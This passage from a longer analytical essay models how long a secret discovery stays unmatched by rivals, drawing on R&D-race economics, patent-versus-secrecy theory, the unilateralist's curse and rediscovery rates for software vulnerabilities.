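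If the input's arrival date is known, the rivals' rates still add up as before, because each rival then succeeds or fails independently. If the date is unknown, multiplying their separate chances of failure gives the wrong answer. Suppose the input is equally likely to arrive today or in ten years, and that each of the five rivals then has its usual rate of 0.1. Each rival has a 68% chance of having found nothing after ten years. Multiplying these five chances gives a 15% probability that the secret lasts that long. The correct figure is just over 50%, because if the input arrives late, none of the five can make the discovery before then.

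Because of the same link, one rediscovery can make the next more likely, even though fewer rivals are left to make it. On day one, a discoverer who does not know whether the input has arrived should put the combined rate at 0.25 a year, halfway between 0 and 0.5. If a rival then succeeds, the input must be available, and the rate for the remaining four is 0.4 a year.

An intermediate result can be the common input. Grossman and Shapiro consider a research joint venture in which both firms receive the first-stage result at the same time. Publishing half of a discovery would similarly give every rival that half at once. In the two-stage example, it would move all five rivals past the first stage and cut the mean wait from 3.5 years to 1 year. The wait could be even shorter if the rivals behaved like Grossman and Shapiro's firms, which spend the most when they are tied in the final stage.

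## When nobody knows how hard the discovery is

The discoverer in the running example knows that each rival has a rate of 0.1 a year. Real discoverers rarely know their rivals' rates, because the rates depend on how hard the problem is, and a single success gives little evidence of that. This uncertainty changes the survival curve even if the average rate stays at 0.5 a year. It also affects the rivals, who have to decide whether to keep spending money on a problem that nobody seems to have solved.

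### Why the hazard rate appears to fall

Suppose the discoverer thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a combined rate of 0.9 a year, or hard, with a rate of 0.1. The secret has a 7% chance of lasting three years if the problem is easy and a 74% chance if it is hard. If it does last that long, there is a 92% chance that the problem is hard, and the discoverer should lower its estimate of the combined rate from 0.5 to 0.17 a year.

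The longer a discovery goes unmatched, the more likely it is to be a hard one, so the discoverer's estimate of the rediscovery rate falls even if rivals search as hard as before. The rate also falls across a large collection of secrets, because rivals find the easy ones first and the hard ones remain. *A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) traces the idea to Proschan in 1963, and *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) credits Vaupel and Yashin with showing in 1985 that a population's death rate can fall in this way even though each individual's risk is constant. Similarly, a falling rediscovery rate among software flaws doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is searching less.

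The discoverer can reason like this only if it can tell that the secret has lasted. A rival that succeeds may also keep quiet, so three years without an announcement are weaker evidence that the problem is hard.

### The gamma-prior model

Two possible rates are too few for most purposes. A gamma distribution allows every positive rate and keeps the algebra short. Let θ be the chance of success per searcher-year, meaning one group searching for one year. A gamma prior with shape a and a scale equivalent to b searcher-years gives each value of θ a weight proportional to

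θ^(a−1) exp(−bθ),

and its mean is a/b. For this example, assume a = 1 and b = 10. The mean is then 0.1, as in the running example, but the prior is very vague, with a 5% chance that θ is below 0.005 and a 5% chance that it is above 0.3.

Suppose the first success comes after 10 searcher-years, which six groups accumulate in 20 months. The probability of that result is proportional to θ exp(−10θ). Multiplying it by the prior gives θ exp(−20θ), another gamma distribution, with shape 2 and rate parameter 20 searcher-years. Its mean is 2/20, still 0.1, because the success came at about the time the discoverer expected.

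For any given θ, five rivals leave the secret intact for t years with probability exp(−5θt). Averaging this over the new distribution gives

S(t) = [20/(20 + 5t)]² = (1 + t/4)^−2.

Medical statisticians use the same formula for patients whose risks differ in ways nobody can observe, a difference they call frailty. In *Individual frailty excess hazard models in cancer epidemiology*, the survival curve is (1 + bH)^(−1/b), where H is the accumulated hazard at the average rate and b is the variance of frailty around a mean of 1. Setting b to ½ and H to 0.5t gives the curve above.

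The combined hazard rate is 2/(4 + t). It starts at 0.5 a year and falls to 0.33 after two years and 0.25 after four. Each year without a discovery adds five searcher-years to the 20 and leaves the shape at 2, so the distribution stays gamma. *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration* cites a result by Abbring and van den Berg that makes this convenient choice of prior less arbitrary. In many models of this kind, the rates among survivors approach a gamma distribution over time even if they did not start with one.

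The table compares this curve with the curve for a known rate and the curve for a discoverer who starts with ten times as much information (a = 10 and b = 100). The average combined rate is 0.5 a year in every row.

| Assumed knowledge of the rate | Median wait | Mean wait | One secret in ten lasts longer than | Chance of lasting 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 1.39 years | 2.0 years | 4.6 years | under 1% |
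| Prior worth 100 searcher-years | 1.43 years | 2.2 years | 5.1 years | 2% |
| Prior worth 10 searcher-years | 1.66 years | 4.0 years | 8.6 years | 8% |

Uncertainty about the rate moves the median wait by about three months but doubles the mean, because a problem much harder than average can add decades to the wait, while a much easier one can only shrink it towards zero. The average rate is not good enough for a ten-year plan, but it is for a six-week embargo, since the chance of the secret lasting that long is 94% in both the first row and the last.

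Starting from an average wait instead of an average rate leads to the opposite mistake. A discoverer who heard only that such secrets last four years on average might infer a rate of 0.25 a year, and therefore a 22% chance of rediscovery in the first year, but on the gamma curve that chance is 36%.

The expected remaining wait also grows as the secret ages, from 4 years at the start to 8 years after 4 years without rediscovery. In the memoryless race it would still be 2 years.

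Multiplying the five rivals' separate chances of failure is wrong here, as it was with the missing input. It would give the secret a 2% chance of lasting ten years instead of the correct 8%.

### What a quick success means for the lead

When the rate is unknown, the winner's expected lead depends on how long the discovery took, because a quick success is evidence that the problem is easy. The median lead would be one year if the first success had come after 2 searcher-years (an estimated θ of 2/12), and 3.3 years if it had come after 30 (an estimated θ of 2/40).

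When rivals build up knowledge, by contrast, a later discovery means a shorter lead. A real discoverer faces both effects. A slow success suggests a longer lead if the groups began with a new problem that nobody understood, because its difficulty is then probably the larger unknown. If they have been refining a well-understood method for years, a slow success mostly means that the rivals are well prepared.

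### Rivals who lose heart

The calculation so far assumes that rivals search at a steady pace however long they go without success. But they don't know how hard the problem is either, and they may start to doubt that it can be solved. In Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning*, firms unsure how easy an innovation is become more pessimistic as time passes without success, so they cut their spending and may leave the race. At a given level of optimism, extra competitors tend to raise each firm's effort, but Malueg and Tsutsui also point out that optimism changes at a different speed when more firms are searching.

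Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, work out the decline exactly for a simpler choice. Each group divides its effort between safe work with a known return and a risky approach that is either good or worthless for everybody. A good approach produces breakthroughs at a rate λ for each group that works on it full time. If K groups do so and none of them succeeds in a short interval dt, the probability p that the approach is good falls by

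Kλp(1 − p)dt.

A breakthrough raises p to 1 at once. For example, six groups might start with p at 50%, and each would have a breakthrough rate of 0.1 a year if the approach were good. If none of them has a breakthrough in three years, p falls to 14%. A group that saw only its own failures would still put p at 43%.

Eventually p is so low that the group prefers the safe work. With a discount rate of 5% and a good approach that yields three times as much as the safe work, a group on its own would stop when p reached 14%, after 18 searcher-years of failure. Six groups that shared their costs and benefits would continue until p was 4%, after 33 searcher-years. Keller and colleagues find that groups acting separately generally stop where the single group would, however many there are, because each prefers to let the others run the next experiment. If the approach does work, the separate groups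 have a one-in-six chance of all giving up before finding out, compared with one in 26 if they had cooperated.

This model assumes that every outcome is public, so it doesn't cover a discoverer who stays silent. Still, rivals who expect to hear about successes would count the discoverer's silence as one more failure. In the example, p would be 18% after three years if only the five rivals had ever searched. Counting the silent discoverer as a failure lowers p to 14%, even though that group alone knows the approach works.

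If rivals give up, the survival curve can level off above zero. When the five rivals in the running example, each with a known rate of 0.1, all stop for good after three years, the curve falls to 22% and stays there. The median is still 1.39 years, but the mean is infinite, and the rivals are no longer certain to make the discovery eventually.

### When one group is seen to quit

Rivals can also learn from who is still searching. In *Competitive experimentation with private information*, Moscarini and Squintani (2010) study two firms that each receive a private hint about how promising a project is. Each firm then sees only whether anybody has won and whether the other firm is still in the race. Both become more pessimistic as time passes without success, but the other firm's presence is encouraging, because a firm with a poor hint would have left.

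When one firm leaves, the other can work out from the date how poor the first firm's hint was. If the remaining firm was planning to leave soon anyway, it leaves at once and regrets not having left earlier, which Moscarini and Squintani call the survivor's curse. Two firms with quite different costs may therefore abandon a project at almost the same time, whereas with public hints they would nearly always leave one after the other.

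Moscarini and Squintani cite fifth-generation computers, an attempt to build massively parallel hardware, as an example of a project that several teams took up and then dropped. Japanese, American, British and European programmes began work in the 1980s and abandoned it in the early 1990s. The case is weak evidence for the survivor's curse, because the few machines the programmes built sold poorly and every team could see that for itself.

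A discoverer that disbands its research team after a secret success would look just like a firm that had lost hope. By Moscarini and Squintani's reasoning, a rival that already had doubts might then quit too, and the secret would last longer. A more confident rival would carry on. Moscarini and Squintani rule out a return to the race because firms seldom restart a line of research they have dismissed, but a cheaper input or a rumour of success might well bring a rival back.

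### What one success tells the other searchers

A rival's progress, by contrast, can make a firm more optimistic about its own chances. In Choi (1991), *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, firms race without knowing the true hazard rate. When one firm succeeds at an intermediate stage, the other falls behind, but the success also suggests that the task is easier than it had feared. Choi describes this reaction as "If you can do that, why not me?" Earlier models with known hazard rates included only the effect of falling behind.

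The gamma model shows how large the second one can be. On the day of the silent success, the six groups have searched for 10 searcher-years. Rivals who assume everyone has failed put their own rate of discovery at 1/20, or 0.05 a year. The discoverer, who knows about the success, puts the rivals' rate at 2/20, or 0.1 a year. An announcement would therefore double the rivals' estimate without telling them anything about the method.

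Whether searchers work harder after learning that someone else has made the discovery depends on the value of coming second. The return on a searcher-year is roughly the discovery rate multiplied by the prize. If their estimate of the rate doubles, searching becomes more attractive only if coming second is worth more than half as much as coming first. A firm that needs the patent might quit, while a government that wants the capability for itself would probably spend more.

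Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, object that Choi's result assumes no firm can hide a success. They let firms conceal their progress. While firms do so, a success makes only the successful firm more confident, and the other firm's estimate keeps falling.

Research can surge after a rival's move even if nobody has learned that the task is easy. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) finds similar surges in a model where both firms know the hazard rates from the start. Both put off an expensive project while its value is uncertain. Once one starts, the other risks losing the patent by waiting, so it may start immediately. In that case, even a discoverer's visible preparations could set off a race.

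### Hiding the method and hiding the fact that it works

A discoverer can keep two separate secrets, the method and the fact that it works. Showing a result while hiding the method still reveals that it works. Keeping that fact secret may provide most of the protection if the idea is more dangerous than the details.

If news of success triples the effort of all five rivals and their rates rise in proportion, the combined rate goes from 0.5 to 1.5 a year and the median wait falls from 1.39 years to 5.5 months. With an effort elasticity of 0.5, the rate would rise only to 0.87 a year and the median wait would be 9.6 months. In the gamma model, tripling the rate reduces the median wait from 1.66 years to 6.6 months.

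The timing of the news also matters. If the discoverer conceals its success for a year and then displays it, the median time from the discovery to a rival's success is 13.5 months under the first of these assumptions. There is a 39% chance that a rival succeeds during the year of concealment, but otherwise the discoverer has at least a full year before any rival succeeds.

Galileo's telescope is a well-documented case of such news redirecting someone's research. In October 1608, Hans Lippershey, a spectacle-maker in the Netherlands, applied for a patent on a device for seeing distant things. Galileo was teaching in Padua and had been working on the physics of motion. In *Sidereus Nuncius* (1610), he recounts hearing a rumour of the device, receiving a letter from Paris that confirmed it, and then setting out to build one himself using the theory of refraction. By late August 1609 he was showing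 the Venetian authorities a telescope that magnified about eight times.

In *The Assayer* (1623), Galileo responds to the objection that the news had helped him greatly by letting him know he was not looking for the impossible. He answers that the news made him turn his mind to the problem, which he might otherwise never have done, but did not make the invention itself any easier. In the model's terms, the news increased his effort without changing the difficulty of the discovery.

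For Galileo, the increase was much more than threefold, since he had not been searching at all. News of success may speed rediscovery more by attracting new rivals than by spurring existing ones. Ten newcomers with a rate of 0.1 a year each would raise the combined rate in the running example to 1.5 a year, the same as tripled effort does. A discoverer that counted only the groups already at work would miss these newcomers.

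Galileo's case isn't enough to estimate a general multiplier. People remember it because he succeeded, and rumours that sent others on fruitless searches left fewer records. He was also answering a critic who had belittled his part in the invention, so he had a motive to play down the help he got. The reports that reached him may also have mentioned that the device was a tube with lenses, in which case he had learned part of the method as well as the fact that it worked.

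## When discoverers choose whether to stay silent

In practice, a discoverer that has stayed silent can reconsider at any time, and so can any rival that makes the same discovery. The models described so far don't include this choice. A firm may hold back an invention to improve it, and a laboratory may hold back a dangerous result until a defence is ready. Waiting makes publication more valuable but risks somebody else publishing first.

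### How long to hold a discovery

Let U(t) be the value to the discoverer of publishing at time t after the discovery, r the discount rate and a the rivals' combined rate. Suppose that silence costs nothing, and that the discoverer gets nothing if a rival publishes first. If it waits for another short interval dt, it gains U′(t)dt as the discovery improves. It loses rU(t)dt because the reward comes later, and it has a chance a × dt of losing U(t) altogether. Waiting pays as long as

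U′(t)/U(t) > r + a.

The discoverer should therefore keep the discovery secret while its value grows faster than the discount rate plus the rivals' combined hazard rate. With a 5% discount rate and the five rivals of the running example, the value must grow by more than 55% a year for secrecy to be worthwhile.

Suppose, for example, that the discovery is worthless in its raw form and approaches its full value of 1 along the curve U(t) = 1 − exp(−t). Its proportional growth rate is then 1/(exp(t) − 1), which starts very high and falls steadily.

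| Assumed number of rivals, each with rate 0.1 | Growth needed to justify waiting | Best time to publish | Share of full value reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% a year | 2.0 years | 87% |
| 5 | 55% a year | 1.0 year | 65% |
| 10 | 105% a year | 8 months | 49% |

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, derive a fuller version of the rule. In their race, N + 1 firms each have a breakthrough at a constant rate λ, and competitors cannot see it. The invention then gains value, quickly at first and more slowly later, until one firm patents and ends the race. Research costs c a year, and each loser receives L. A firm patents at the time T after its breakthrough when

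U′(T) = c + rU(T) + Nλ[U(T) − L(T)].

Firms wait longer when coming second is worth more. If it is worth half as much as coming first and research costs nothing, the growth needed to justify waiting falls from 55% to 30% a year, and the discoverer in the example waits about a year and a half. A laboratory that doesn't mind who gets the credit can wait even longer.

The hazard in this rule is the rate at which rivals make the discovery, even though only a rival's patent ends the race. The discovery and patent rates are equal because every firm waits the same time T after its own breakthrough, which delays all the patents equally. Other firms may already have the invention when the first one files. If six firms each wait a year before filing, there is a 39% chance that at least one of the other five already has it by then.

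Hopenhayn and Squintani argue that fear of being overtaken can make firms patent too early, before they have developed their inventions properly. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, knew that others were working on a telephone and rushed to file his patent application before he had finished the invention. But a firm also ignores what its competitors spend while the race continues, which pushes it towards patenting too late.

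To see which effect might dominate, they fitted an extended model to summary figures from American seed breeding in the late 1980s. In the fitted model, the socially best research time was 43% longer than the time firms actually took. They could not observe how fast an unpatented seed gains value, so they chose that rate to match the other figures, which makes the 43% more an illustration than a measurement. Weakening patents raised the social value by 46% if only two of the four firms could then stay in the race, but by only 5% if all four stayed. As in the earlier models, the number of rivals mattered most.

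There is some direct evidence that competition leads discoverers to disclose sooner. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite a survey of 1,478 American manufacturing laboratories, which found that firms delayed disclosure when they were not in patent races, and a study of patent records, which found that races sped up disclosure. They concede that nobody has systematically measured the fear of being overtaken.

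### When disclosure stops

Song and Zhao find the opposite order, in which firms disclose early successes and hide late ones. Two firms work on a two-stage project. The first stage is either solvable, at a rate H, or impossible, and neither firm knows which. The second stage is solvable at a known rate μ and has a prize p₂. A firm that discloses a first-stage solution receives a prize p₁, or half of it if the other firm has also solved the stage. Disclosure also gives the other firm the solution, so both can work on the second stage. A firm that hides its solution works on the second stage alone. Only the first stage costs money, and a firm can quit at any time without the other noticing, but cannot come back.

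One can work out the equilibrium backwards. A firm that has neither succeeded nor heard of a success grows steadily less confident that the stage is solvable, and it quits once the expected reward from further search no longer covers the cost. A firm that succeeds just before that point keeps quiet, because disclosure would keep its competitor from quitting. A firm that succeeds much earlier discloses at once to secure the whole first prize, since it can't expect its competitor to quit soon and the competitor may well solve the stage too.

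In Song and Zhao's numerical example, the unit of time is the average time one firm needs to complete the first stage if it is solvable. The first stage has an 80% chance of being solvable, and the second takes twice as long on average. The prizes are 1 and 0.2, and research costs 0.8 per unit of time. Firms disclose any success before time 0.103, hide any success between 0.103 and 0.294, and then quit. If research costs 0.2 instead, firms disclose successes until 1.346 and quit at 1.537.

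The period of hiding lasts 0.19 in both cases, because its length depends on the prizes and success rates but not on the cost of research:

ln[H(p₁ + p₂)/(p₁H − p₂μ)]/(H + μ).

The period grows without limit as p₂μ approaches p₁H. Hiding is therefore most attractive when an intermediate result is worth little in itself but gives a valuable head start on the next step.

Once hiding begins, a firm learns less from its competitor's silence, which no longer means that the competitor has failed so far, only that it has not finished the whole project. In the expensive version of the example, a firm that quits still thinks there is a 73% chance that the first stage is solvable. If it is, there is a 17% chance that the competitor has already solved it.

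In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, the invention improves while the firm holds it. In *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017), researchers also let private breakthroughs mature before disclosing them. In Song and Zhao's model, the solution stays the same while the competitor gets closer to giving up. A rival with a rough early result is therefore likely to hold it for a while and then publish, but one that succeeds late, when others in the field are discouraged, may never publish the intermediate step.

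The choice also depends on the size of the final prize. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms that can develop a product with an old technology or first look for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster technology can patent it and license it to the other firm, or hide it. The firm hides it if the prize is very large and the law strongly protects prior users, meaning firms that were already using an invention when someone else patented it. With weaker protection or a moderate prize, the firm patents and licenses the technology.

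Part of the reason is that a patent reveals how far the firm has got, and the competitor can respond by dropping its own research and rushing to finish with the old technology. The firm also learns from applying whether the competitor already had the new technology, because a competitor that had it would challenge the application.

### Secrecy or a patent

Commercial discoverers can choose between secrecy and a patent, which makes the invention public in return for a legal right to exclude others. In Horstmann, MacDonald and Slivinski (1985), *Patents as Information Transfer Mechanisms*, the innovator knows more than its competitors about the profits they could make, and a patent may not block every profitable imitation. The idea, as Harter explains it in *The propensity to patent with differentiated products*, is that competitors can infer from a patent that the field is profitable. Horstmann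 and colleagues conclude that a firm will patent only some of its innovations.

The risk of rediscovery, by contrast, encourages inventors to patent. Kultti, Takalo and Toikka (2007), in *Secrecy versus patenting*, ask why firms patent even though surveys typically find that secrecy protects inventions better. They answer that an inventor who keeps quiet may be leaving the patent to a competitor.

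Their two-firm example makes this precise. Let β be the chance that the competitor has made the same invention, s the chance that secrecy protects it from leaking, and p the chance that a patent holds up. Suppose the competitor files whenever it succeeds. A silent inventor then profits only if the competitor has failed, with probability s(1 − β). An inventor who files profits with probability p(1 − β/2), because two applicants have an even chance of getting the patent. Filing is better when

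p/s > (1 − β)/(1 − β/2).

A patent has to be at least 95% as protective as secrecy if β is 10%, 67% if β is 50%, and 18% if β is 90%.

Kultti and colleagues extend this to many inventors, where a random number of others have the same invention. If that number averages 0.5, the chance that nobody else has it is 61%, the same as the chance that the five rivals find nothing in a year. All inventors keep quiet if patents are less than 61% as protective as secrecy, and all of them file if patents are more than 77% as protective. Between those limits, some file and others keep quiet, even though their inventions are identical. If the average is two, the limits fall to 14% and 31%.

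All inventors in the model decide simultaneously, so it does not include the passage of time. It also gives an independent inventor no right to keep using what someone else has patented, and Kultti and colleagues note that such a right would weaken the incentive to file for a patent. Even so, if firms patent the inventions that others are likely to make, the ones they keep secret are disproportionately hard to rediscover. The long lives of old trade secrets are therefore weak evidence of how long a typical invention would have stayed secret.

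A discoverer who fears misuse can't prevent it by filing for a patent, because the application should contain enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce the invention. Rivals may not share this fear, and a rival who worries about losing the patent may publish the dangerous method almost as soon as they discover it.

### Rivals who also keep quiet

Outsiders usually see announcements, not discoveries. Suppose that each of the five rivals publishes its rediscovery at once with probability one half, and otherwise keeps quiet for good. By time t, a given rival has published with probability ½[1 − exp(−0.1t)], so the chance that none of the five has published is

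[½ + ½exp(−0.1t)]⁵.

This reaches one half after 3.0 years, whereas the median time to the first rediscovery is still 1.39 years. Halving all the rates would give 2.8 years. The 3.0-year figure is longer because a rival who succeeds quietly has stopped searching and will never publish. There is a 3% chance (one in 32) that all five keep quiet and the discovery never becomes public.

The right median depends on whom the discoverer is worried about. The five rivals can use the discovery as soon as they make it, but groups in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, who could apply the method but not discover it, have to wait for someone to publish.

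Suppose that two years have passed without an announcement. Over two years, a given rival finds nothing with probability exp(−0.2), or 0.82, and makes the discovery but keeps it secret with probability 0.09. The chance that a rival who has not published has found nothing is therefore 0.82/0.91, or 90%. The chance that this is true of all five is 0.90⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one rival already holds the discovery. Someone who didn't know whether anyone had announced would put that chance at 63%, so two years of silence are only mildly reassuring.

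| Assumed chance that a rediscoverer publishes | Median time to first publication | Chance that nobody ever publishes | Chance that a rival holds it after two silent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.39 years | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.55 years | under 0.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 3.0 years | 3% | 41% |
| 20% | 10.4 years | 33% | 56% |

In the 50% case, the chance that a rival holds the discovery rises to 75% after five silent years. If rivals only delayed publication, as Hopenhayn and Squintani's firms do, the chance would stop rising. For example, if each rival published exactly a year after its rediscovery, silence today would mean that nobody had succeeded more than a year ago. The chance that someone had succeeded in the past year would be 39%, whether the silence had lasted two years or ten.

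If rivals may stay silent, a lack of announcements is also weaker evidence that a problem is hard. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard problem, knowing for certain that the discovery had stayed secret for three years raised the chance that the problem was hard from 50% to 92%. If rivals publish half the time, three years without an announcement raises it to just 74%.

### The holder most inclined to publish

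The calculation treats publication as a matter of chance, but holders who care about the public good decide by judging whether publication would help or harm, and their judgments may differ. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this makes publication too likely, even if no holder is selfish or biased. Any one holder can publish, so the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about publication.

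In their model, publication has a true value V, and each of N holders estimates it with an independent random error. A holder publishes if its estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one holder publishes is

1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and V is −1, so publication would be a mistake. A single holder would publish with probability 16%. The chance that somebody publishes is about 50% with four holders and 58% with five.

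Each rediscovery adds another holder who might publish. If the five rivals in the running example judge publication in this way, each publishes its rediscovery with probability 16%. The median time to publication is then 17 years, and there is a 58% chance that at least one rival eventually publishes by mistake. Holders who have read the same arguments would tend to make the same errors, which lowers the chance that any of them publishes but raises the chance that they all do.

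Holders can correct for the curse by publishing only if their estimate of the value of publishing exceeds a threshold above zero. Each should consider what it would believe if every other holder had considered publishing and decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when true values also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two holders and 1 for four. In the example, if all five rivals used a threshold of 1, the chance that at least one eventually published would fall from 58% to 11%.

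Holders who know each other can make better decisions by pooling what they know or by voting. Silent rediscoverers usually can't do either, because they don't know who the others are and asking around might reveal the secret. They can still imagine how a majority of likely holders would vote, and make the same choice.

Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that history seems to favour people who broke ranks, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in the past may have been so deferential that a push towards acting alone did some good. Neither reply settles whether people who hold a discovery today publish too quickly or too slowly.

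A secret that several discoverers have kept can still come out when another group makes the same discovery. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and none had revealed it. Then staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, who thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, pieced the mechanism together and published it. A discoverer who considered only governments would have missed the group most inclined to publish.

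A holder's judgement can also change. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could start an explosive chain reaction. He assumed, correctly, that others were doing similar experiments, and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which according to Bostrom and colleagues set off the British bomb project. An event like the outbreak of war can change many holders' minds at once, so a long silence may end much more suddenly than it would in a model where holders decide independently.

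## Measuring rediscovery in software vulnerabilities

Software vulnerabilities are flaws that let an outsider misuse a program, and they provide the best data for testing these models. Many people search for them. Some, such as intelligence agencies that want to use the flaws, keep what they find secret. Others report a flaw to the software's maker, which often records any further reports of it until it publishes a fix.

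Researchers began counting repeat reports of the same flaw because of a dispute about patching. In 2005, Eric Rescorla argued that finding and patching flaws does little good in the long run (Herr, Schneier and Morris, *Taking Stock*, 2017). The reasoning is that a patch can draw attackers' attention to a flaw they might never have found (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, 2023). The argument only works if rediscovery is very rare. Andy Ozment responded by counting the flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 that were credited to more than one discoverer. He found 14, or 7.69% of the total. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 12%, but it is not negligible.

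### Turning a share into a rate

Ozment's 7.69% is not a hazard rate, because it leaves out how long the other discoverers had. If other people rediscover a share p of flaws within time t, and the rate is constant, then

rate = −ln(1 − p)/t.

Solving the survival curve for the rate converts the share of vulnerabilities rediscovered in a given period into an annual rediscovery rate. If 10% are rediscovered within three months, the rate is 0.42 a year, while 10% within a whole year gives 0.11.

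Atefi's team measured both p and t for two web browsers, Firefox and Chromium (the open-source code behind Google Chrome). They collected more than 31,000 reports up to September 2022 and counted a repeat as a rediscovery only if it came from a different person. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to their figures, with the mean time to patch as t.

| Software | Share of flaws rediscovered | Mean time to patch | Implied rate per year |
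|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable releases | 8.63% | 81 days | 0.41 |
| Chromium, development releases | 4.26% | 12 days | 1.29 |
| Firefox, stable releases | 9.27% | 74 days | 0.48 |
| Firefox, development releases | 12.37% | 103 days | 0.47 |

Judging by the rates, flaws in Chromium's development releases, which mainly testers use, are easier to rediscover than those in its stable releases, which ordinary people use. The rate is three times as high in the development releases, even though less than a sixth as many outsiders reported flaws in them. The share of flaws rediscovered is only half as high there because developers patched these releases so quickly that few people had time to find the same flaw again. Atefi and colleagues also conclude that flaws in stable releases are harder to find.

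The rates are rough, since patch times vary and a second report may prompt developers to patch faster. They also cover only the first two or three months after a flaw is discovered. At 0.41 to 0.48 a year, other people would rediscover 34% to 38% of stable-release flaws within a year, but only if the rate stayed constant.

### A secret stockpile

In 2017, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon's study of deliberately withheld flaws. It describes 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) that an unnamed private research group held between 2002 and 2016. The study treats the group as a stand-in for a government.

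Some of the flaws were still secret when the data ended, so only their minimum lifetimes are known. Leaving out these censored observations would make secrets look too short-lived. RAND therefore used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical statisticians apply to patients still alive at the end of a trial. When one of n flaws under observation stops being secret, the method lowers the survival curve by 1/n of its current height. A censored flaw counts toward n until its own data run out.

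The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter ended within 1.5 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5. A constant hazard with the same mean predicts quartiles of 2.0 and 9.6 years, so the third quartile fits almost exactly, but the early losses came somewhat faster than predicted. The hazard was 0.19 a year up to the first quartile and 0.14 a year between the first and third quartiles.

Differences in difficulty between flaws would produce a mild decline like this, but so could chance. A constant rate would leave 80% of exploits surviving at 1.5 years, compared with the observed 75%, and a sample of 207 can easily be off by that much. The 6.9 years is also the area under an exponential curve, so the data were bound to agree with a constant hazard to some extent. According to The Intercept (2017), the researchers found no pattern in which exploits lasted. Exploits did not end sooner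 when the flaw was severe or the program was widely available. Ablon suspects that the sample was too small to reveal such differences.

RAND's separate figure for rediscovery implies a much longer wait than the 6.9-year life. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the stockpile, which converts to a rate of 0.059 a year and a mean wait of 17 years. A 6.9-year life corresponds to a rate of 0.145 a year. The rates differ partly because software upgrades stopped some exploits from working even though no one had found the flaw.

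The counting method also lowers the 5.7%. At the end of each interval, the study counted the flaws that had become public and removed them. New flaws entered the stockpile throughout the interval, so on average a flaw had less than a full year to be rediscovered. Over all 14 years the share was 40%, which would convert to 0.036 a year if every flaw had been in the stockpile from the start. The rate of public rediscovery for this stockpile is probably between 0.059 and 0.145 a year.

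A government with a secret flaw mostly wants to know whether its adversaries have it too, but RAND could compare the stockpile only with flaws that became public. Ablon acknowledges that comparing several private collections would have been better. The 5.7% excludes rivals who rediscover a flaw and keep quiet, and there could be many. If only one rediscoverer in five disclosed the flaw, a public rate of 0.059 a year would mean a total rate of about 0.3.

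The data are also hard to check because the group is anonymous and the list of flaws is secret. Herr and colleagues say this makes replication very difficult. A group that develops exploits has an interest in people believing that secret flaws stay secret. The lifetimes may well be right for these 207 exploits, but there is little reason to treat 5.7% as a general rate.

### Public bug reports

Herr's team counted repeat reports in public and company records instead. The October 2017 revision of their paper covers 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity. At least two parties had independently reported 12.7% of them. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it was 2 out of 57.

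The July edition put rediscovery at 15% to 20% within a year. It relied on Chrome's own duplicate labels, but Google's testing software had generated many of those duplicates, and in other cases the same person had reported a flaw twice. Correcting this and adding newly accessible records lowered the share for each browser by about three percentage points. The revision also dropped a thought experiment about American intelligence agencies, in which Herr and colleagues had suggested that rediscovery of the government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the previously unknown flaws that people detect in use each year.

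The Android records also show when the second reports arrived:

| Time since first report | Share reported again | Implied annual rate since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13.9% | 1.80 |
| 3 months | 20.2% | 0.46 |
| 6 months | 21.6% | 0.07 |
| 1 year | 21.9% | under 0.01 |

The July edition dated the same data differently, with 13.9% of vulnerabilities rediscovered within 60 days, 20% within 90 and just over 21% within 120. Those figures imply a rediscovery rate of about 0.9 a year for the first 90 days and roughly 0.15 after that. Google supplied the Android dates only by month, so the shape of the early decline is uncertain. The rate falls sharply after about three months with either set of dates.

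Most of that collapse probably comes from patching. Once a patch is public, nobody gains much by reporting the flaw again, so recorded rediscoveries stop even if criminals keep finding it. A flaw that Google patched after 80 days still counts in the total but can no longer receive a second report. Converting 21.9% a year to a rate of 0.25 therefore understates how quickly people rediscovered flaws while they could still report them. The browser rates of 0.41 and 0.48 avoid this problem by using the time to patch, and they are seven to eight times RAND's 0.059.

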